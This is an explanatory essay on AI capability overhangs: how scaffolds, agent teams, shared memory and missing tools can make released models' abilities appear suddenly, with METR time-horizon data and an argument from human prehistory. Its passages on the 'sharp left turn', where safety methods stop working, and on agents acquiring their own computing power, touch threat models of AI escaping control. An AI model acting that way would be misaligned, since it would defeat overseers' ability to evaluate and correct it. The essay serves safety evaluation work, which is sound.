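In November 2026, an AI system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known open problem about quantum computers. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about random data cannot, for most such data, use exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in 2009, and an attempted solution from 2019 turned out to be wrong (Aaronson, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026).

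The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran the system. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), PSI developed the research system internally, and it used an Anthropic model that was not available to the public. Most people who might have tried the problem before therefore had access to neither the model nor the scaffold. The success of the two together has at least three possible explanations.

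| Combination | If the new model was enough | If the new scaffold was enough | If both were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, older scaffold | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| New model, older scaffold | proof | no proof | no proof |
| Older model, new scaffold | no proof | proof | no proof |
| New model, new scaffold | proof | proof | proof |

All three explanations predict the proof PSI obtained, but they have different implications for the overhang. If the new scaffold was enough, models already on the market could have contributed to such a proof, but nobody had worked out how to get it from them. If the new model was enough, the proof is evidence of progress in training and doesn't show whether older models had hidden abilities. If both were necessary, people who tested the new model in an ordinary scaffold would have underestimated it.

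PSI could help separate these explanations by running its system with an older model that cannot look up the published proof. Success would be strong evidence that the older model had a large overhang, but failure would be harder to interpret, because a model with a small chance of finding the proof might need many more attempts or a scaffold designed around its weaknesses.

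## Gains from teams of agents and shared memory

In the demographic account of prehistory, a large population can keep skills that a small one loses, even if the people in both are equally able. The AI counterpart would be a model that achieves more when many copies of it run at once and exchange results. Each copy, called an agent, has its own context and tools.

A team of agents can beat a single agent in three ways. Suppose 100 agents have to rebuild a program whose source code is lost. Each could write the whole program and someone could pick the best version, but this only adds more attempts, as with pass@k. The agents could also divide the labor, each writing a different part. Or they could accumulate knowledge. One agent might work out how to read an obscure file format and save its code, and later agents could start from that code and improve it. Only accumulation resembles cumulative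 culture, because it lets an agent use a technique it might never have worked out by itself.

### Discussion compared with extra attempts

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyzed nine studies of agent teams. In one of them, a debate among five copies took more computation than using the most common of their first answers, and was less accurate. A single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, the debate 71.5 percent, and the most common first answer 74.7 percent.

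Across the nine studies, teams beat one attempt by a single model in 123 comparisons that also included repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the single model got several attempts.

Discussion can do harm because it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a share *p* of the agents are right. In each round, an agent that is wrong has a chance *a* of switching to the right answer, and an agent that is right has a chance *b* of abandoning it. The share that is right then changes by

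(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

If *a* is 30 percent and *b* is 10 percent, a group that starts at 60 percent rises to 66 percent, but a group that starts at 90 percent falls to 84 percent.

Copies of one model also tend to give the same answers. If the correlation between their answers is *ρ*, then *N* agents are worth only

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 30 agents are worth about 1.9, and no number of agents is worth more than 2. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this mainly with small models. On hard multiple-choice questions, copies of one model already agreed so closely that 30 debating agents gave no more variety than one. On math problems, 30 agents were worth about 6 when each only reconsidered its own answer, but 1.8 after a debate.

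Different models vary more than copies of the same model. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Recent models also differ in which tasks they can solve. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of repairing security flaws in software, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of 250 tasks at least once in four attempts, while Opus, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226. However, the three models had 12 attempts in total, and Opus would probably have solved a few more tasks with another eight.

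### Dividing the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In the simplest teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their results. Other teams had a coordinator, let agents debate as equals, or did both. The table shows the change in score for each type of team relative to a single agent, averaged over models.

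| Task | Single agent's score | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On a sixth benchmark, which tested command-line tasks, separate agents did 2 percent better than one agent, and teams with a coordinator did 19 percent worse than one agent. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 percent.

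Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. But even agents that never communicated beat the single agent by 57 percent, so most of the gain came from covering more material rather than exchanging information.

Splitting a planning task among agents works badly because each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could see the inventory. The messages between agents still used budget that the team needed for reasoning, and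 a short message can leave out details that a single agent would have had in its context. In tasks like this, an agent may also act on a plan that a teammate's last move has made obsolete.

Kim and colleagues estimate that, on a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each agent too little for reasoning. They also found that teams tended to do worse when a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of tasks. This threshold is tentative because it is based on six benchmarks and the office tasks are a partial exception.

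The budgets were also not entirely equal, because teams took on average between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as single agents, despite having the same limit on total steps. The extra turns make the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less convincing. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and later ones may coordinate better.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found a similar result for questions that require linking several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, one agent matched or beat the teams. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent cannot use its whole context well, or when the team can use more tokens.

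Large software projects may meet both conditions. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of agents, all running GPT-5.6, six hours to reproduce five complex programs. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 20.7 percent with eight, 26.5 percent with 32 and 28.8 percent with 128. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, it rose from 33.9 percent with one agent to 55.1 percent with 1,024. A safety tester who ran one agent for six hours would have missed this gain. But the larger teams also used more computing. Running 128 agents for six hours takes 768 agent-hours, and one agent with 768 hours might have done as well.

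Extra agents also help little if nobody can check their work fast enough. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a project that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once. The graphics chips were only about 13 percent busy because programs were queuing for tests. Reorganizing the tests, along with a few other changes, raised the number of programs evaluated per hour 3.6-fold on the same chips.

### Building on other agents' results

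Agents that share no records waste effort repeating one another's discoveries. In one *AutoScientists* (2026) experiment, six agents tried to improve a language model's training without seeing one another's work. Five of them found the same first improvement within two experiments, and about a third of the group's budget went to duplicate work. Some later found different improvements, but no agent could combine them. The group's best error score was 0.9833, against 0.9777 for the full system with shared records (lower is better). The full system ran 71 experiments and the separate agents ran 50, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

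*CORAL* (2026) followed four agents that shared code and notes while trying to make a program run faster. When an agent built on another's code, it improved the result 17 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for all attempts. Two-thirds of new records came from building on another agent's code. This is good evidence of accumulation, although agents probably chose the most promising code to build on, which would raise their success rate.

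Sharing has also contributed to new mathematics. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents raised the lower bound on this number in 11 dimensions from 593 to 604 on EinsteinArena, a public platform where agents can read and extend one another's solutions. The result alone does not show how much of the gain came from sharing and how much from the number of attempts.

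The same uncertainty applies to the largest group described here so far. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) set up about ten thousand research agents with labs, grants and peer review. One lab reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30 percent less computing, but the labs that tested the claim disagree about it. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with unorganized agents on the same budget.

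### Whether stored lessons keep helping

Many scaffolds let an agent save what it learns to a skill library, a collection of instructions or code it can look up during later tasks. The model's weights don't change, so any improvement comes from the library. If culture works as a ratchet, performance should keep rising as the library grows.

So far, library size alone has helped little. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that an unpruned library improved performance by 2.1 percent on average. In the SkillsBench results cited by *SoK* (2026), skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by 1.3 points on average and helped in only one of five setups.

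The right skill is harder to find in a large library. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a model picked the right skill 96 to 98 percent of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, but only 64 percent of the time from a library of 256. Better organization can delay this decline, and pruning also helps. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills for spreadsheet tasks left accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rose only after the system had also marked down bad skills, reaching 36.4 percent with the final library, compared with 30.0 percent with no skills.

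Checking matters most when later work builds on earlier results. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, adds a skill to its library only after the code has worked in the game. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), small models solved math problems, checked one another's solutions and saved those that passed. Average accuracy was 54.8 percent with the full method and 37.8 percent without the checking. Zhuang also trained the models on the saved solutions, so the result partly reflects teaching.

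Even correct lessons can get worse if a model keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it could already solve. The model turned these solutions into general lessons, which it revised after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. In its repeated rewriting, the model had dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied and merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle.

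Newer models that managed their own memory did better, but their scores also rose and then fell.

| Model | Without memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 was still ahead of its starting point at the end.

Deleting a false rule from an agent's memory may not remove its effects, because the agent may derive the rule again from the record of mistaken actions it took while following it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, therefore had agents keep the raw records of past tasks, write fresh advice from them for each new task, and discard the advice afterwards. After ten rounds, this method scored highest in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on simulated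 science tasks, the score was 27 percent without memory, 34 percent with stored rules, 44 percent with raw records and 53 percent with temporary advice. Memory can therefore greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights, as long as the original records are kept.

### The population model applied to agents

The copying loss (*α*) and the variation among learners (*β*) in Henrich's equation are different for AI agents. An agent can copy a file exactly, so *α* can be zero. The smallest population that can keep a skill is then exp(−0.577), or about 0.56, so one agent is enough. Small group size should therefore never cause the loss of a skill saved as working code.

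Rewriting shared notes reintroduces the loss that comes with copying. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, memory decayed because of repeated revision, not a shortage of learners. A larger team that revises its notes more often might therefore lose knowledge faster than a small one, the opposite of what Henrich predicts for people.

*β* is probably small among copies of one model. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95 percent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. If so, adding copies should help less than adding people, and mixing different models should help, as it did for Yang and colleagues. But Kim and colleagues found that teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average when they mixed strong and weak models than when they used only strong ones.

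In the *Agensh* results for pandoc, gains grew somewhat more slowly than the logarithm of the group's size, the relationship in Henrich's equation. Going from one agent to 128 doubles the team seven times, and this added 17.1 points. At the same rate, three more doublings, to 1,024, would have added about 7.3 points, but they added 4.1. This is a rough check, because it covers only one program and the share of tests passed is not the same as Henrich's skill score.

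Partial contact between group members has helped language models in at least one experiment, much as Derex and Boyd had found with groups of students. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) found that groups whose members moved between subgroups outperformed both single models and groups in which everyone was always connected.

Agents can also pass on things that the recipients could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents developed new languages and transmitted some of them to newcomers, including agents that could not build such a language alone. The language was outside those newcomers' zone of latent solutions, but not outside that of the agents that invented it, so this is not a culture that no individual could have produced.

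These experiments have not tested the prediction most important to the demographic account, that skills disappear below a minimum population. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) came close by giving agents a shared text store that steadily decayed. The agents preserved their records by rewriting them, but every group had three members. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) shows mathematically that collaboration could create a different threshold, above which a population of agents that acquires its own computing power would keep growing, but does not test this. A direct test of Henrich's threshold would vary the number of agents while keeping the total computing budget and the rate of decay fixed, and measure whether small groups lose difficult skills that large ones keep.

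## Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

In Henrich's model, a population can grow slowly for centuries, pass the size needed to keep a difficult skill, and then seem to acquire the skill all at once. An AI system's abilities can seem to appear just as suddenly, even when everything that produces them changes gradually. This can happen for several reasons, some of which would give a safety tester much more warning than others.

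### Small improvements in long tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes the task about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). At 98 percent per step, it completes the task about 67 percent of the time.

| Success rate per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
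| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see almost no successes until the model got each step right about 98 percent of the time, and then a steep rise in the success rate.

These figures assume that any mistake makes the whole task fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that success can be much more likely if the agent recovers from its mistakes, but cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. A scaffold could catch some of them. If a model makes a mistake in 10 percent of steps and the scaffold catches and repairs four-fifths of those mistakes, only 2 percent of steps go wrong. Success on the 20-step task then rises from 12 to 67 percent with no change in the model's weights.

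In both cases, reliability can improve gradually, in the model or in the scaffold, and only the result on long tasks looks sudden. A tester who measured the success rate per step and how often the system recovered from errors could have roughly forecast the jump.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for predicting how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, its success rate has a half-life. Under this rule, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same success rate.

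Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than this rule predicts, and Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the slower fall doesn't imply a declining failure rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. At a length of 100 minutes, it succeeds about 25 percent of the time. Ord's rule then predicts about 6 percent at 200 minutes, but the agent succeeds 12.5 percent of the time, because nearly all the successes come from tasks with the longer half-life. The failure rate seems to fall when the two kinds of task are pooled, even though it is constant within every task.

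Zhao therefore examined how often repeated runs of the same task agree. In older data on five leading models, the results are evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task, but they depend on assumptions that nobody can check with those data. The failure rate may even rise during a task, or the time a human needs may be a poor guide to difficulty. Either would make it risky to predict success on long tasks from success on short ones.

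### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as those "not present in smaller models but … present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). Their examples included arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Small models did no better than chance, but above a certain size, scores rose quickly. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that dangerous abilities might appear just as abruptly when developers trained larger models.

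Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. At 70 percent per digit the figure is 17 percent, and at 90 percent it is 59 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

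Any pass mark can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Suppose a model's scores on an exam vary around an average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the pass mark is 70. As the average rises from 40 to 80 in steps of 10, the pass rate rises from 0.1 percent to 2, 16, 50 and then 84 percent.

Later work has not settled on a single explanation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another proposal, in which larger models get predictably better at using examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning makes them better at following instructions. On that view, many seemingly separate new abilities come from a general improvement. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in very small models, so perhaps scoring does not explain every jump. *From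 Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, prompt and set of questions change, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation probably covers many of the original examples, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. A program for breaking into a computer either works or doesn't, and a nearly correct one may be useless to an attacker. Such tasks have a real threshold for success, however researchers score them, so smooth progress below it still ends in a sudden change in what people can do.

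*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) counts an ability as emergent only if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. This is the more useful definition for safety. By this standard, the five-digit arithmetic would not be emergent if someone had tracked the accuracy of each digit. But testers can make such predictions only for abilities they have thought of, and they need to know roughly where the pass mark is.

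The dispute is also about differences between models, whereas a capability overhang concerns a single model. If an ability appears when a developer trains a larger model, the developer at least has a chance to find it before release.

### Methods that someone has to discover

Suppose 10,000 people try unusual prompts on a released model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of finding one that greatly improves the model's results. On average, somebody will find it after 100 days. If 100 days pass without success, the expected wait is still another 100 days, so a long quiet period doesn't mean that a discovery is near or that it will never come. Once someone posts the prompt online, all 10,000 people could be using it within days.

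Real searches differ from this because people try the obvious ideas first. Some methods also spread slowly, as step-by-step prompting did. A finished scaffold should spread faster, because the next person only has to download it.

Here the suddenness comes entirely from the model's surroundings. A tester can safely predict that users will find some improvements, but can hardly predict when, or how large the gains will be. If a user finds an improvement and keeps it private, others may first learn of it from its effects.

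### A missing tool or permission

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults in its servers but doesn't let it log in to them. Over two years, successive versions of the assistant improve from fixing 10 percent of faults in a laboratory to fixing 80 percent, but they still fix none on the company's servers. Then an administrator grants access, and the share of faults fixed on those servers rises from zero to 80 percent in an afternoon.

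The missing part can be trivial. When METR (2026) tested two models in new scaffolds, its scoring software rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. The staff noticed and rescored those runs. If they hadn't, the models would have seemed to lack abilities they had.

This kind of jump is easiest to forecast when people know what is missing. The company, for example, could have tried the assistant on a copy of its servers at any time. A jump is much harder to forecast when the missing part is a tool nobody has built yet.

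### How METR measures time horizons

The longest record of how AI agents' abilities have changed comes from METR, the evaluation organization mentioned earlier. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

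*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes and the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes.

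A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. The success rate is an average, and an agent's chances vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of similar length. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

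METR chooses a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small set of practice tasks and fixing any failures unrelated to ability. It mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, a simple loop and Triframe, which resemble the simple loop and the three-role scaffold in Starace's experiment. Many people suspected that these scaffolds led METR to underestimate the models, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their own coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

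In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code and in the simple loop, and GPT-5's in Codex and in Triframe. It repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the effect of chance. Opus did better in Claude Code in 50.7 percent of the samples, which is nearly a tie, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5 percent. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

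This may still be consistent with Starace's experiment, in which the right scaffold raised some models' scores by more than 20 points. METR compared scaffolds that were all reasonably good, and it had already chosen one that suited each model. Its early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using one scaffold for both would have lowered one model's score. The uncertainty was also large enough to hide a moderate difference between scaffolds.

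### New models or better elicitation

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. These are some of the results.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
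| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The time horizons of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR's latest time-horizon update, published on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Models still did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

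The growth comes from new models. Each point on the chart is a different model, and time horizons rose roughly 90-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. METR has seen much smaller changes from altering the scaffold or software around a fixed model. When METR moved to new testing software, o3's horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 56 to 59. Even a scaffold that doubled a model's horizon would match only about 3.6 months of progress at the latest rate.

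However, the series probably wouldn't reveal a large overhang if there were one. METR usually tests a model soon after release, with the methods available then, and rarely retests it to measure improvements that users have found since. To measure those, it would have to run old models in the best current scaffolds, on the same tasks as before.

Better elicitation may also account for some of the improvement in new models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before, and links this to the increasing use of reinforcement learning. If Yue and colleagues are right that such training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, some of the rise on METR's chart came from developers drawing out what their base models could already do. The post's forecast was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not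 slowed by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

Performance on individual tasks can jump more than the overall trend. METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one AI research task, while its successor, Opus 4.6, passed every attempt. A few such tasks can change the overall time horizon substantially. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but only about 7 hours when METR excluded the tasks it had made public. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks.

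Other jumps may come from how ability is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that for AI systems, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, would require much more improvement. The overall pace is less sensitive to measurement choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, although an error in those times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

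Even when one measure follows a steady trend, another can jump unexpectedly. Forecasters used data up to April 2026 to predict models' no-CoT time horizon, which is how long a task they can do without writing out any reasoning. The median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solved so many of the tasks. This jump, too, came with a new model.

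Performance at work may follow yet another path. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as those from the company data. Naam derived the benchmark estimates from another index, not from METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But if the gap is anywhere near that large, someone watching METR's chart could misjudge when an ability will become useful in practice.

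### How fast is too fast

For safety, a change is sudden if the people who have to respond find out too late to do so, so suddenness depends on them as much as on the AI. Suppose a software company needs 30 days to repair a weakness and get the repair to its customers. The company has time if tests show models getting steadily better at exploiting such weaknesses over six months, but not if someone posts a scaffold that brings the same improvement in three days.

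METR says that one of its evaluations takes at least one to two weeks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9 percent in two weeks, so a careful tester can keep up with the trend. If a government takes two years to pass a law, horizons would grow roughly hundredfold before it passes.

The trend may speed up as AI does more of the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may reach this threshold "imminently", and Cotra thinks it already has. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 to 1.8 months, horizons would grow by about 19 percent during a two-week evaluation, which is still manageable. But the hundredfold growth would take one year instead of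 two.

A developer can delay releasing a new model until testing is finished, but nobody can delay a new method for using a model that is already out. Once the developer learns of the method, it can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. If it has published the weights, though, people can keep using their copies.

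## The argument from human prehistory to AI, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument that prehistory is a warning about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans had the capacity for modern behavior long before they expressed it.
2. Changed circumstances, not changed brains, brought that behavior out.
3. Trained AI models resemble early humans in the respects that matter.
4. So trained models may have large abilities that new circumstances will bring out suddenly.

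None of the premises supports the word "suddenly" in the conclusion. The argument also needs the claim that human behavior changed suddenly. The table shows what each archaeological account implies.

| Claim | Revolution account | Gradualist account | Demographic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity came long before the behavior | No | Hardly, because the two developed together | Yes, by assumption |
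| Circumstances brought it out | No, a mutation did | Only in part | Yes |
| The change was sudden | Yes | No | Possibly, where a population passed a threshold |

Only the demographic account can support the whole argument. People who combine Klein's sudden change with the unchanged brain from Powell and colleagues rely on two contradictory theories. Sterelny and Hiscock's view that ways of life became decoupled from innate ability also supports the claim about circumstances, but they describe a slow change. Even Klein's revolution took about 10,000 years, or some 400 generations.

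### Being able to do something and being able to learn it

Work on living foragers makes it easier to believe that early people had the capacity. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, Stibbard-Hawkes examined the belongings of three African forager groups and found that these belongings would leave archaeologists little sign of symbols or complex tools, though nobody doubts that the groups have modern minds. Equally able populations can leave very different records because they choose different materials for cultural and practical reasons, and some materials last much longer than others.

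In *Hominin cognition*, a reply to 21 commentaries, Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) suggests that archaeologists reconsider their default assumptions about ancient minds. A minority of the commentators questioned whether modern cognition should be the default. Their objection is reasonable, because early people did not necessarily have modern minds just because poor remains are compatible with them. Preservation does not explain everything, either. Stibbard-Hawkes cites a study by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, which concludes that the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was not due to better preservation.

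Even if early people did have the capacity, it was only a capacity to learn, like the capacity to learn to read before there was writing. A model with that sort of capacity would need further training before it could do the task, but the argument's conclusion is about abilities that a new prompt or tool brings out at once. "Capacity" therefore changes meaning between the first premise and the conclusion, which seems to me the most serious flaw in the argument as people usually make it.

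One can repair the flaw by comparing an early human population to a team of agents that share a growing store of working code, rather than to a single model. The team is a closer match because the agents' weights stay fixed while the store improves. But then the ability belongs to the agents and the store together, and somebody has to pay for the computing that builds the store.

### A better example than behavioral modernity

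Circumstances alone cannot bring out every skill. Planer and Tennie (2025), in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, point out that other animals cannot acquire some human skills even when people raise the animals as humans. The second premise needs this kind of test, in which researchers give a learner the richest surroundings available and see what it can do. For apes, the result shows that brains matter. Nobody can run the test on people from 150,000 years ago, whose brains had a different shape from ours.

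A reader of an essay on AI and evolution, discussed below, identified two sudden jumps in human capability. The first, behavioral modernity, quickly made humans far more capable than other human species. The second, which began with farming, quickly made complex agricultural societies far more capable than other human groups. The reader asked why a second jump happened at all once there were enough behaviorally modern people, and suspected that the cause was general features of human intelligence that AI might share.

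Farming better supports the argument that circumstances released a hidden capacity. People took it up independently in several parts of the world, long after their ancestors had separated, and the same mutation is unlikely to have occurred in each place just beforehand. Renfrew's argument from shared ancestry also covers this period. But thousands of years passed between the first farms and the first writing, so farming supports the claim about circumstances much better than the claim that the change was sudden.

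### Pope's case that the human jump was a one-off

People on AI safety forums have debated the third premise, that models resemble early humans, at length. Most of the debate is about how humans arose from apelike ancestors, and whether AI will make a similar jump in ability when developers train better models. That question is broader than whether a single model has hidden abilities, but both depend on what allowed humans to express their abilities.

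A common term in this debate is "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a point at which AI suddenly becomes much more general and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Soares cited human evolution as evidence that this could happen. Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the jump in human capabilities had a cause with no counterpart in AI.

In most species, on this account, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. Only its genes carry over, and these change very little in one generation. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself about twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in 20 years, while evolution makes one adjustment in the same period. If culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it keeps about 120,000 adjustments per generation. If each is worth at least as much as one step of evolution, culture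 advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Humans jumped ahead when they began to pass on knowledge that used to die with each generation.

AI developers put most of their computing into one large model, rather than training billions of small ones and deleting each before starting the next, so they waste far less. The large model's successor usually starts from scratch, but it uses so much more computing that keeping the old model's training would add comparatively little. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a later summary of the debate, compares training to a single continuous lifetime.

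Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers use ordinary hubcaps, so they have no reason to expect explosions. AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but Pope expects either to cause a smaller jump than culture did.

This argument is good for training but weaker for what happens after release. Copies of a released model work on millions of tasks, and whatever each copy figures out is lost when its context is deleted, unless a scaffold saves it, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* reports that at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman named continuous learning as what AI still needed to become generally intelligent. If the lost knowledge is as valuable as Pope thinks it was for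 animals, preserving it should help enormously. So far, shared memory has brought useful gains in some experiments and losses in others, but nothing close to a 100,000-fold acceleration.

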